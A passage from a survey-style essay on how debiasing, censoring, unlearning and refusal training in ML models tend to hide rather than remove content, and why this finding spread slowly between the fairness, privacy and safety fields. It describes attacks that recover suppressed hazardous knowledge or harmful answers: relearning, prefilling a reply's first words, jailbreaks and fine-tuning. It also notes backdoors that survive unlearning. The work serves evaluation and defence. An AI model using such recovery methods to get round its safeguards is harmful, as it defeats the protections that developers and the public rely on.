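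### Race, prestige and formality

The dialect experiments avoid the ambiguity of "black" and "white", but translating a tweet into standard English also standardizes its spelling and makes it more formal, so a model might rate the original lower because it looks careless. Hofmann and colleagues tested this with Appalachian English, a dialect of the eastern United States, and with text containing random errors. They report that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against nonstandard text could adequately explain the stereotypes. They also tested eight features of African American English separately, including the use of "finna" for something about to happen. All eight evoked the stereotypes, some much more strongly than others.

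Prestige still seems to account for part of the effect. Kondapally and colleagues cite work in which models attached more negative traits to some German dialects than to standard German, a comparison that involves no Black dialect. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, compared judgments about housing across standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The Nigerian varieties help separate the effects of race and prestige because both are Black African varieties but only one is a standard language. Abdullah and Orji conclude that racial identity and prestige both contribute. Either prejudice harms an applicant, but there is no reason to expect training against racist statements to remove a prejudice against nonstandard grammar.

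### Suppressed or never targeted

Hofmann and colleagues write that human feedback obscures racism on the surface while leaving it unaffected at a deeper level. Their explanation of the dialect results suggests that the training simply didn't address dialect prejudice, because common datasets for it contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Kalluri says in Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* that developers seem to have ignored covert racism or been unaware of it. If so, they trained against overt prejudice rather than trying and failing to remove dialect prejudice, and it was a mistake to take the improved scores as evidence about prejudice in general.

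Training could even make dialect prejudice worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a study of reward models, which score responses during RLHF. These models often gave higher scores to standard English than to African American English, and their accuracy was 4 percent lower on average for the latter.

The word tests provide better evidence of suppression. Developers do train models against stereotypes about women and careers, and about race and crime. Across the four model families, reasoning reduced bias most in these two areas. Claude's scores show that such stereotypes can remain in a model that avoids them under one setting.

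Kondapally and colleagues did target dialect prejudice. They fine-tuned models to give a tweet in African American English the ratings that its standard version had received on its own. This reduced the gap for some traits when the models rated tweets one at a time. When the models rated the two versions side by side, the improvement did not hold consistently across traits, and naming the dialect still produced pronounced bias.

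## What the cases share and where they differ

The attempt to train away dialect prejudice went much like the earlier cases. The ratings improved in the format the researchers had trained on, but less reliably elsewhere. The table below gives one well-measured experiment for each of the six cases.

| Target content | Measure the method improved | Recovery test | Access the test needs | What came back | Did developers claim removal? |
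|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias in word embeddings | Position between "she" and "he" | Clustering and a new classifier (Gonen and Goldberg) | The vectors | 86 to 97% of words sorted by original bias (chance is 50%) | Nearly: they said applications could use the vectors without amplifying bias |
| Race, gender and age in representations of tweets | Accuracy of an adversary trained with the encoder | Fresh classifier on the frozen encoder (Elazar and Goldberg) | Representations | 56 to 63% accuracy, against 59 to 72% without censoring (chance is 50%) | Some implied it by reporting only the adversary's score |
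| Facts about invented authors | Probability of the forgotten answers | Relearning on text without the answers (Hu and colleagues) | Further training | Missing book titles in over 70% of tests, after brief unlearning | Not here, but the developers of the Harry Potter model did |
| Hazardous knowledge | Closeness of one layer's representations to a meaningless point | Retraining on some facts and testing on others (Deeb and Roger) | Further training | At least 88% of the original accuracy, guesses included | Yes, with reservations in the paper but not in the announcement |
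| Harmful abilities behind refusals | Ratings or examples that favour refusals | Supplying the start of a harmful answer (Qi and colleagues) | Control of the reply's first words | Harmful answers in 42 to 57% of cases | OpenAI claimed only that harmful answers were rarer |
| Racial prejudice | People's ratings of replies | The same message in two dialects (Hofmann and colleagues) | Outputs only | Stereotype strength of 0.153 without human feedback, 0.187 with it | Not for dialect |

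### The argument behind the pattern

The cases fit a single argument:

1. Developers choose a measure because it is a sign of the unwanted content.
2. Their method changes the model until the measure improves.
3. The model also carries the content in ways that the measure does not register.
4. The method leaves enough of those other carriers in working order.
5. Therefore the measure improves while the content stays recoverable.

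Without the fourth step, which is easy to leave out, one can conclude only that the content *may* remain. A method aimed at one measure can destroy everything else as well. Gradient ascent did so at the highest learning rate Xu and colleagues used, where even retraining on the forgotten texts restored almost nothing. Each case therefore needs a recovery test to determine whether the other carriers survived.

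Word embeddings most clearly support the claim that the measure is only a sign of what researchers want to remove. Gonen and Goldberg write that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's association with gender but does not determine it. Embeddings are also the purest example of a method that acts directly on the measure used to judge it, since the edit sets the projection onto that direction to zero by construction. Refusals fit the claim badly because a developer who rewards refusals usually wants refusals. The refusal rate is then the goal itself, and it is a sign of ignorance only if someone takes a refusal to mean that the model lacks the knowledge.

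Elazar and Goldberg provide good evidence, separate from their censoring experiments, that content has other carriers. They took DeepMoji, a network that other researchers had trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis, and trained a classifier on its representations. The classifier predicted race, as inferred from dialect, with 84.7 percent accuracy, compared with 83.9 percent for a network they had trained specifically for that task. Features that help to predict emojis evidently also distinguish dialects. The word lists about "black" and "white" provide the weakest support, because what seemed to be a second carrier of racial prejudice may have been an association with colours.

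The best evidence that a method can leave the other carriers intact comes from the hazardous-knowledge case, where retraining on one set of facts restored most of the accuracy on facts outside that set. The evidence from the tweets is weaker, because censoring removed more than half of the recoverable signal in one task. For refusals, the direct evidence comes from small networks that count letters or write children's stories.

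### How much remained

The full title of *Lipstick on a Pig* says that debiasing methods cover up gender bias but "do not Remove" it. The abstract says, more carefully, that they are "mostly hiding the bias". Title and abstract differ more in some of the later cases.

The cases differ in how much of a classifier's advantage over guessing remains after the method is applied. Splitting the words into two clusters matched the original bias of 99.9 percent of them before the 2016 edit and 92.5 percent afterwards, so about 85 percent of the advantage remained. For race in the emoji task, the newly trained classifier's advantage fell from 14.5 points to 6.0, so 41 percent remained. Across Elazar and Goldberg's four combinations of task and attribute, the share remaining ranged from 41 to 84 percent. For types of scene in photographs, only about 6 percent remained after information-theoretic censoring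 followed by de-censoring, and the task itself would explain most of that.

These shares depend on the unit. If two groups are equal in size and errors are equally common in both, a classifier with accuracy *a* supplies this many bits about which group an example belongs to:

1 + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*)

On this scale, the edited embeddings keep 62 percent of what the clusters had revealed, and the censored tweets keep 17 percent. The lead over guessing is a suitable measure when the concern is unequal decisions, while bits are suitable when the concern is what an observer could learn from many messages by one person.

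Little or nothing was removed in the case of dialect prejudice, where the covert scores did not change significantly, or in the case of most facts that models had learned in pre-training. Some information was clearly removed in the case of the tweets. Some may also have been removed in the case of the invented birthdays, since Deeb and Roger's test could not distinguish two of the three unlearning methods from real removal.

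A partial reduction also helps more with some kinds of content than others. Halving a bias may halve the harm it does, but a telephone number is useful only when complete, and someone who can check guesses by dialling them can keep trying until one is correct.

### One finding or several

The best reason to call this one finding is that the tests follow the same logic in all six cases. The reassuring score came from something the method had acted on directly or from questions much like those in its training, and a test that had played no part in the design then gave a different result. Researchers can apply this logic without knowing how a model stores anything. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reaches the same conclusion for unlearning in general, that stronger suppression need not mean better removal.

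The pattern also extends beyond the six cases. In their position paper, Yoon and colleagues discuss data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples that make a model misbehave, for instance whenever a certain trigger appears. They cite experiments in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behaviour even when the forget set consisted entirely of planted examples. A benchmark that tested only whether the model could repeat the planted text would have missed this failure.

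The main objection is that the recovery tests are not interchangeable. An embedding consists only of its vectors, so information that nobody can read from them is gone. In a larger network, the weights can hold knowledge that can't be read from the representations. This is why probes found almost nothing in models altered by RMU, which scrambles representations of hazardous text, even though retraining recovered most of the knowledge. A researcher who used the test from the embedding case, training a new classifier on the vectors, would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

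The aims differ too. Yoon and colleagues distinguish requests defined by a dataset from requests defined by a policy. A request to delete certain records can be judged against a model retrained without them, but a request to forget bomb-making has no such standard, because somebody has to decide whether it covers only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of chemistry as well. Similarly, "Forget Stephen King" might mean his biography, his novels or quotations from them. On this view, refusal training sets a policy about what a model should say, so a model that could still explain how to build a bomb has not failed at deletion, because nobody requested deletion. Dialect prejudice fits the pattern even less if, as Hofmann and colleagues suggest, the training never addressed it.

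These objections refute the claim that the six cases reveal one fact about neural networks. The explanations have little in common. Embeddings spread gender over many coordinates, adversaries stop improving during training, and unlearning can strengthen neurons that oppose an answer. Refusal training mainly changes the first few words of a reply. A remedy for one problem may not help with another. Adding adversaries, for example, would not make refusal training affect more of the reply.

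Once a method has optimised a measure, a good score on that measure is not enough to show that the content is gone. This holds in all six cases, but its consequences differ. For embeddings, censored representations and unlearning, it counts against claims of removal that developers made or implied. For refusals and dialect prejudice, the error lies mostly with readers who infer too much from good behaviour. The finding also does not predict how much content will remain, which varied from almost everything to almost nothing.

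### What removal seems to require

Exact retraining, linear erasure with a proof, and filtering the pre-training data did better than the other approaches, and none of the three depends on lowering a score.

Retraining and filtering keep content out of the model. Sharded retraining gives reason to believe a record is gone because the resulting weights were trained without it, so the developer doesn't have to anticipate every way someone might look for it. Filtering gives a similar assurance if the filter catches all the relevant documents.

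*LEACE* works on a finished representation. Its assurance comes from stating that it covers only linear classifiers and proving that they can do no better than a constant guess. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) aims to cover every possible classifier. In its toy example, each of two groups has two points, and a curved boundary still separates the groups after LEACE. The paper's own method moves the points of one group exactly onto those of the other, so no classifier can tell the groups apart. The hard part is achieving such an exact match in real data.

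Even provable removal can harm a model's performance. *LEACE* erased all linear information about parts of speech from the input to every layer of a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The model's average error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69, so the damage came from the information erased, not the number of directions. Nobody would want to remove this information in practice, but the result suggests that removal will harm performance whenever a model relies on the same information for ordinary tasks.

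Filtering also complicates the recovery tests. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by adjusting internal representations until the models answered 32 biology questions correctly. The same adjustment raised scores on other multiple-choice questions, but not when the models judged each answer separately. The researchers suspect the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. If so, a model can appear to recover knowledge even when it has little to recover.

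How quickly a model relearns can mislead in both directions. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) experimented on models of up to 1.03 billion parameters, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. For some models, they also took one gradient ascent step on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

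| Largest model | Tokens of medical text needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering of individual medical tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering with suppression during pre-training | 2.09 million |

The suppressed model had trained, in reverse, on the removed documents, and the filtered model had not. A tester who went by speed alone might still conclude that the filtered model had hidden knowledge and the suppressed model had none, because the filtered model learned faster. Lacking knowledge is different from being hard to teach. An open-weight developer may care more about how hard the model is to teach, while a person with a right to erasure presumably cares about whether the knowledge is gone.

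These filtered models progressed quickly, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted relearning from some 300 million tokens of biology papers, but the two experiments measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of particular facts. The suppression also had limits. With more fine-tuning, the suppressed model's error on medical questions fell to the level of the token-filtered model's, and suppression had already made the model somewhat worse at biology questions than filtering alone had.

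Extra training on the unwanted subject does not always help. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model rewrite the biology papers from their fine-tuning attack to contain false information, and mixed the rewritten papers into the final phase of training. They found no compelling improvement over filtering alone, and the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions often went up.

### When suppression is enough

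Removal may be more than a developer needs. Deeb and Roger concede that safety might require only that information be hard enough to reach, but they worry that developers tend to overestimate how hard it is to reach because nobody can try every jailbreak. Yoon and colleagues likewise accept that withholding an answer is often enough when the aim is only to control outputs.

Shankar and colleagues rank defences on three levels and relate them to the access people have to the model. The first, behavioural suppression, holds under ordinary conditions against people who can only send prompts. The second weakens the knowledge but leaves it in the model. The third, true forgetting, would hold even against someone with the weights. By this ranking, suppression is a reasonable choice only while the developer keeps the weights private and does not let customers fine-tune the model freely.

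Whether suppression is enough depends on how much harm a failure would do, as well as on access. If a chatbot occasionally recites a verse of a song, the developer can correct it and perhaps pay for the mistake. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and Khatua, 2026) studies requests from songwriters or publishers who want a model to stop reproducing a work, where suppression is the stated aim. Simple searches for matching text produced forget sets that gave only weak suppression. Choosing the data with the test in mind almost completely stopped the model from reproducing the requested passages. That can be enough for the rights holder, but it also made the model worse for other users by damaging its performance on works that nobody had asked it to forget.

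When the risk is that a model helps someone build a weapon, one failure may be too many. If each jailbreak attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can look for repeated attempts and cut the person off, so much of the protection comes from monitoring. The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor how others use it or recall the copies. Methods designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult have not reliably made up for this. Deeb and Roger tested one such method, RepNoise, and after trying many learning rates, they recovered as much accuracy by fine-tuning the protected model as by fine-tuning the original.

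Fairness needs a different rule because usually nobody is attacking. A company that sells a finished hiring program can measure the program's decisions, and if those are fair, it may not matter that gender can be recovered from one of the program's layers. But if a company releases embeddings for others to build on, it can't measure the decisions their programs will make. Elazar and Goldberg prove that if no classifier can recover an attribute from a representation, then in their balanced setting every decision based on that representation meets three standard definitions of fairness. Suppression doesn't guarantee this for programs not yet written. With LEACE, refitting the profession classifier was enough to undo most of the improvement.

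Access and the chance of harm may not matter to a legal duty to delete data. If the law requires a record's influence to be removed, a model does not comply just by never mentioning the record, however safe its weights are. Deletion from the weights may not be enough either. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* points out that AI agents, which use tools and store memories, can hold recoverable material derived from the deleted data outside the model.

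Filtered models can still use a paper that appears in the prompt, and this can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company with private weights could give its model a database of hazardous biology only when it is serving trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. Anyone else who jailbroke the model would still be using one that had never learned the material.

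## Whether the finding travelled between the fields, and what held it back

In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg warned researchers not to judge a censoring method by the score it trains against. Six years later, Deeb and Roger made a similar case about unlearning without citing them. Citations show which earlier results an author thought worth mentioning, and for what purpose. They are imperfect evidence of what the author knew, because people leave out papers they have read and include some they have only skimmed.

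### What the reference lists contain

Three of the papers with negative results were published late enough to cite an earlier one from another case. The table compares their complete reference lists with the findings already published by then.

| Later paper | Earlier finding from another case | Citation |
|---|---|---|
| Gonen and Goldberg, 2019 | Censoring leaves race recoverable from tweets (2018) | None |
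| Song and Shmatikov, 2019 | The same | Two, both as an example of the technique |
| Song and Shmatikov, 2019 | Gender bias survives in edited embeddings (2019) | None |
| Deeb and Roger, 2024 | All three findings on embeddings and censoring | None |

This sample of three reference lists is small and excludes papers that may have cited more widely, such as Hu and colleagues' work on relearning and Qi and colleagues' work on refusals. It can show that the finding sometimes failed to pass between fields, but not how often.

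Gonen and Goldberg did not cite Elazar and Goldberg's tweet experiments, though they must have known of them, since Goldberg co-wrote both papers. They list only nine references, but they had an obvious occasion to include this one. In a footnote they say they would expect another debiasing method, which trains embeddings against an adversary, to fail too, though they had not checked. The tweet experiments would have supported that expectation, but they based it on the fact that the adversarial method used the same definition of bias as the two methods they had tested. Elazar and Goldberg had also written that work on embeddings deals with biases about the world, whereas they were concerned with information about a text's author. A researcher who accepts this distinction has less reason to cite work on one subject in a paper on the other.

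Song and Shmatikov knew of the tweet paper. They cite it twice, each time in a list of works that use adversarial training. Both lists also include a 2018 paper on private text representations by Yitong Li, Timothy Baldwin and Trevor Cohn. Elazar and Goldberg had criticised that paper by name for reporting only the adversary's accuracy, but Song and Shmatikov list the two papers together as examples of the same technique.

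In the later paper, Song and Shmatikov also overlook the tweet experiments when they claim to be first. Their main subject is what they call overlearning, in which a network trained for a simple task learns to recognise sensitive attributes unrelated to that task. They write that, apart from a remark in another paper's acknowledgments, the phenomenon "has never been described in the research literature". But Elazar and Goldberg had reported it the year before. Their networks carried information about race, gender and age before any censoring, even with balanced data. The two teams even used the same collection of tweets for part of their work. Song and Shmatikov's claim to priority is therefore too broad, although they added a good deal, including the results on photographs and the de-censoring test.

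Deeb and Roger cite work on unlearning, jailbreaks and fine-tuning, but none on debiasing or censoring. Jain and colleagues also mention no research on debiasing or unlearning in the related-work section of their wrapper paper, although their introduction lists biased outputs among the behaviours developers use fine-tuning to reduce.

### What did pass between fields

Fairness researchers were reading work on privacy, as their criticism of Li, Baldwin and Cohn shows. The idea of measuring relearning time travelled further. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto had measured it in image classifiers. Deeb and Roger credit them, along with later papers that used the measure, including the re-examination of the Harry Potter model. They also object that relearning time lacks a reliable baseline, a problem their own test avoids by retraining on some facts and testing on others.

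The literature on censoring already contained a partial answer. Song and Shmatikov had compared each model they retrained for a new purpose with a model trained from scratch on the same few examples. In one test, the new training set was 4 percent the size of the original, and the retrained gender classifier identified people 15.07 points more accurately than the model trained from scratch. This comparison provides the kind of baseline for relearning that Deeb and Roger found missing, but it would have been of little use to them because a language model trained from scratch on a few hundred facts would learn hardly anything. A large gap would therefore show only that pre-training helps.

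The weakness of refusals also became widely known and changed what researchers worked on. Deeb and Roger say that researchers introduced several unlearning methods in the hope of overcoming the shortcomings of training on human feedback, which jailbreaks and brief fine-tuning can defeat.

The advice to attack one's own defences reached unlearning research from adversarial robustness, a field outside the six cases, rather than from the researchers who had learned the same lesson by testing word embeddings. Adversarial robustness is the study of whether a model withstands inputs designed to fool it, and its researchers had also seen defences fail against new attacks. Deeb and Roger recommend that anyone who claims to have removed knowledge should try to recover it, and they say that a 2019 guide from that field, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, inspired their recommendations.

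Some researchers have worked in more than one of the fields. Shauli Ravfogel, who led the work on repeated projection in embeddings, co-authored a 2024 paper on evaluating unlearning from inside a model. Deeb and Roger cite that paper as earlier evidence that unlearning is weak. Pratyusha Kalluri worked on fair representations in 2019 and on dialect prejudice in 2024. Robert Kirk, one of the three lead authors of the wrapper experiments, gave Deeb and Roger help or feedback on their paper. The fields were therefore not completely isolated, though these links don't prove that the finding travelled with these people.

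### Co-authorship in safety and ethics research

Two studies have measured how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, the field to which most fairness research belongs. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled papers and authors by the balance of safety and ethics keywords. They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations among authors with at least two papers stayed within one field.

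That figure is less informative than it looks. Roytburg and Miller class 51 percent of these authors as mixed, yet their percentages leave no room for a mixed group. They report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' were with their own kind. For every collaboration between the fields, that makes 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics, so the share within a field is

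(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831

This matches the overall figure. The calculation must therefore have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side.

The labels also depend partly on the collaborations themselves. A joint paper full of safety keywords moves all of its authors toward the safety label, so co-authors tend to be labelled alike. Under the strictest definition, a safety author has no paper with an ethics keyword and an ethics author has none with a safety keyword, so the two could never write a paper together. Roytburg and Miller found significantly less separation when they shuffled the labels at random. But shuffling also breaks the built-in link between a paper and its authors' labels, so the comparison cannot show how much of the separation comes from researchers preferring to work within their own field.

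They also conclude that a few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lay on 88.1 percent of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics. The figure was still 86.4 percent when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration would appear in the same network however the authors were divided. Chains of up to five links connected 23.6 percent of pairs of safety researchers, 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, and 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure the ethics researchers were further from one another than from the safety researchers.

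The study is a poor guide to the six cases for other reasons too. Its keyword list puts "debiasing" and "data privacy" under ethics and "jailbreaking" under safety, and omits "unlearning". The study also excludes preprints, where much safety research first appears. Roytburg and Miller say that co-authorship measures social and institutional separation and may miss other exchanges of ideas.

### Engagement with the other field's ideas

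For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it deals with the other field's positions (engagement) and how far it combines the concerns of both fields (integration). Of the 3,536 papers with full text available, 95.4 percent scored below 3 on both scales and were counted as disengaged.

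About 21 percent of all the ethics papers and 34 percent of the safety papers mentioned the other field and still counted as disengaged. An entry in a list of related work scores only 2 for engagement. The way Song and Shmatikov cited the tweet paper would score no higher, which seems fair. But techniques borrowed purely as methodology also score only 2 for integration. A safety paper that made good use of a recovery test from fairness research could therefore count as disengaged if it did not discuss that field's positions. So the 95.4 percent does not show that tests fail to pass between the fields.

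The scoring is also uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was modest. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, it was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations and changed their scores where they found them convincing, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. These higher figures are not an independent check, because the model had influenced the human scores.

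Their comparison of topics is more relevant to the six cases. None of the 59 papers that scored high on both scales dealt with methods for making models robust to attack, compared with 20.19 percent of the disengaged papers. Papers that engaged with the other field in any way raised discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers did, but offered fairness methods less often, though these differences were not individually significant. The two fields evidently engage with each other more on values and governance than on technical work. Researchers who encounter the other field only in debates about priorities could easily miss a technical finding about how to test a method.

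Neither study treats privacy as a separate field, so neither shows whether findings passed from fairness to privacy, as happened with the tweets and photographs, or from privacy to safety, as happened with relearning time.

### Separate communities and different words

A divide between communities could explain why Deeb and Roger cite no fairness research, but it cannot explain the omissions of 2019, when contact between researchers was evidently not enough to spread the finding. Goldberg belonged to both teams, and Song and Shmatikov had found the relevant paper but took only its technique.

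The teams' different vocabularies would also make earlier work hard to find. The table lists each team's terms for suppressed content and for the test or process that recovered it.

| Work | Suppressed content | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Gonen and Goldberg | Hidden bias | Clustering, bias by neighbours |
| Elazar and Goldberg | Leakage from a representation that is not "guarded" | Attacker network |
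| Song and Shmatikov | Censored attributes | De-censoring, re-purposing |
| Jain and colleagues | Wrapped capability | Revival |
| Deeb and Roger | Hidden information | Retraining on T |
| Hofmann and colleagues | Covert prejudice | Matched guise |

The fields sometimes stated the conclusion in almost identical words but used different terms for the unwanted content and the method. Gonen and Goldberg wrote that debiasing was "mostly hiding the bias, not removing it", and Deeb and Roger wrote that most of the information was "hidden, not removed from the weights". Researchers normally search by the terms for content and method, so someone who searched for "unlearning" in 2024 would not have come across "leakage" or "overlearning". Similarly, a paper on bias is unlikely to turn up in a search about hazardous knowledge, even when it makes the same distinction.

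Differences in vocabulary explain the gap between fairness and safety better than they explain the gap between fairness and privacy. The work on tweets and the work on photographs both used the term "adversarial training", which probably led Song and Shmatikov to the earlier paper.

### Narrow conclusions and inherited measures

Elazar and Goldberg addressed their conclusion to people who use adversarial training on text. They said that an externally trained attacker must verify the adversary's score, which is close to a general rule about testing. But unlearning involves no adversary, so to apply the advice there, a reader has to replace "the adversary's score" with "whatever score the method was designed to improve". The paper doesn't suggest this replacement, though it is easy to make once someone points it out.

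The evidence came from one kind of data and one technique, which justified the narrow wording. A sweeping conclusion would have been wrong in some cases, such as photographs of scenes, where one form of censoring left little more than the task required. Broader claims did not attract more notice from safety researchers. Song and Shmatikov told regulators that a model can be put to a new purpose even after its training data is erased, which is directly relevant to unlearning, but Deeb and Roger do not cite that paper either.

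Measures of success spread among researchers more easily than warnings did. Gonen and Goldberg credit Bolukbasi and colleagues with establishing the standard measure of gender bias, a word's position along the gender direction. The developers of gender-neutral GloVe and of the adversarial method in the footnote both adopted it. To show that a new method improves on an old one, researchers need to score both in the same way, and the old method's measure is the obvious choice. But the new evaluation then misses any bias that the old measure misses.

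Inherited measures help explain why several teams in one field could make the same mistake. They explain less about what held the finding back between fields, because privacy and safety researchers had their own measures. Separate measures may even have made each failure look like a local problem. A reader who learns that the gender direction misses most gender bias may conclude that embeddings need a better measure, without suspecting that the accuracy scores used to judge unlearning could have a similar flaw.

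### Incentives and reasons for hope

The citation record offers little direct evidence on whether academic incentives held the finding back. Researchers gain more from a new method than from showing that an old one fails, but the negative results were publishable. The tweet paper appeared at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. Several of these papers also offered something new. Elazar and Goldberg proposed training against several adversaries at once, Song and Shmatikov introduced de-censoring, and Deeb and Roger presented a new kind of evaluation. Perhaps a negative result is easier to publish with a new contribution. It may also be easier to misremember, because a paper that sets out a technique in full and then tries to improve it is easy to cite as an example of the technique.

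The claim that nobody had described overlearning could also come from a desire for novelty, or from an oversight. There is clearer evidence against the idea that inventors avoid criticising their own methods. Nathaniel Li led both the paper that introduced RMU in March 2024 and a study that August in which people jailbroke models protected by RMU. Deeb and Roger cite that study as proof that hand-written attacks can succeed where many automated ones fail.

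Researchers also had good reason to think a new method might work where others had failed. Refusal training changes a model's replies, whereas RMU changes the representations the model uses to compute them. Gender-neutral GloVe acted during training instead of afterwards, and Gonen and Goldberg call that the right approach even though it failed their tests. Some hopes were partly justified, since Deeb and Roger could not recover the facts after two of the three unlearning methods in their experiment with invented birthdays. It would therefore have been too pessimistic to conclude from the embedding results that all removal methods fail.

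A different mechanism is a good reason to try a method, but the method still needs a recovery test. RMU's developers ran several. Better knowledge of fairness research might not have changed much, because fairness researchers usually tested recovery by training a new classifier on frozen representations, and RMU had already passed a linear version of that test.

### Rediscovery

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientific discoveries are normally made by several people independently. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 cases. He held that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem.

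The later cases fit this well. By 2024, anyone could download an unlearned model and train it further, and several teams did so within months of one another. Researchers working on the same problem at the same time recognised one another's results. Deeb and Roger list three other papers from that year with evidence that unlearning is weak, and present their own results as confirmation. Jain and colleagues describe two contemporary papers as further support for their claim that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's abilities. If Merton is right, a field that misses another field's warning will still make the discovery, but later. The delay was about three years for word embeddings, where nobody had a comparable warning to draw on, and about four months for the Harry Potter model.

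Don Swanson, an information scientist, described a different problem in 1986, which he called undiscovered public knowledge. Some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers lose circulation in the cold, tend to have unusually viscous blood. The two groups of papers did not cite each other, and nobody had put them together and drawn the obvious inference that fish oil might help.

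Suppression mistaken for removal fits Swanson's description only in part. Each team could draw its own conclusion without the others' papers, so most of this was repetition rather than separate findings that had to be combined. Safety researchers also already knew the general principle as Goodhart's law, which states that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. Roytburg and Miller included the term among their safety keywords. Knowledge about particular tests remained scattered, for example that a fresh classifier can succeed where an adversary with the same architecture has failed, or that a failed probe gives little information about the weights. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that fields working in parallel without contact may rediscover each other's concepts and tools.

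Rediscovery also gives stronger evidence than repeating the same experiment would, because a team that doesn't know an earlier result cannot copy its design or look for the same answer. When researchers reach similar conclusions from word vectors, tweets and questions about historical dates, using tests they devised separately, a flaw in any one test is unlikely to explain them all.

The six cases are not fully independent, because Goldberg worked on two of the early papers and two teams shared a source of tweets. More importantly, each case is known because a later test contradicted an earlier claim. A method that passed every recovery test would not be among them, so their agreement is weak evidence of how often removal fails.

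Independent rediscovery also cannot replace direct replication. Barrett, Elazar and others revisited the tweet experiments in 2019 and found that much of the leaked signal for gender and age was specific to one sample of users, which experiments on unlearning or refusals could not have shown.

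## How machine learning research keeps and loses negative results

Someone who reads only the 2018 tweet paper will not learn that Barrett and colleagues qualified its results a year later, because a paper does not cite work that came after it. Journals can attach corrections to published articles, but machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that the largest conferences generally cannot attach corrections. They have no editorial board with the power to withdraw a flawed paper, and they leave corrections to its authors.

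A negative result therefore has to last in some other form. Researchers can cite it, summarise it in a survey, build it into a benchmark, insist on it when they review papers, or take it with them when they change fields.

### Citations

Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of Doc2Vec, a method for representing whole documents as vectors. The paper that introduced it has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has said that the other's results were not reproducible, but a reader would have to piece together his comments from across the internet.

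Publishing a critique does not ensure that people see it. The online journal Distill published a reply to a well-known paper on why image classifiers are easy to fool, and the reply has about 2 percent as many citations as the original. That figure probably overstates the neglect, since people often cite a paper for reasons unrelated to the criticism. Even a citation may preserve little of a finding, as when Song and Shmatikov cited the tweet experiments only as an example of the technique.

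### A testing norm from adversarial examples

Researchers who study adversarial examples have kept their negative results mainly as a rule about testing. An adversarial example is an input, typically a picture, altered slightly so that a classifier misclassifies it. Many researchers have proposed defences, and others have since broken most of them.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports bypassing ten methods for detecting altered inputs. It recommends testing any new defence with the strongest known attacks, including attacks by someone who knows how the defence works. Researchers call testing against such an informed attacker an adaptive evaluation.

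*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) provides the most informative count. It examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network but offered no mathematical proof. The usual test of such a defence uses a gradient to find the small changes to a picture that most increase the classifier's error. Seven of the nine made that gradient useless, so the test found little even though pictures that would fool the classifier still existed. With better tests, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. The probes that found almost nothing in RMU models misled people in a similar way, because RMU had disabled the probes and left the knowledge in place.

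Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test has stopped working. One is that attackers who see only a network's outputs succeed more often than attackers who can read its weights, even though the latter can do everything the former can. Another is that attacks sometimes fail even when testers may change a picture without limit. These checks are more useful than a list of past failures because readers can apply them to a defence that nobody has broken yet.

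In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues collected such advice into a guide for reviewers and readers as well as developers. They wrote that most papers proposing defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect".

### How far researchers followed the norm

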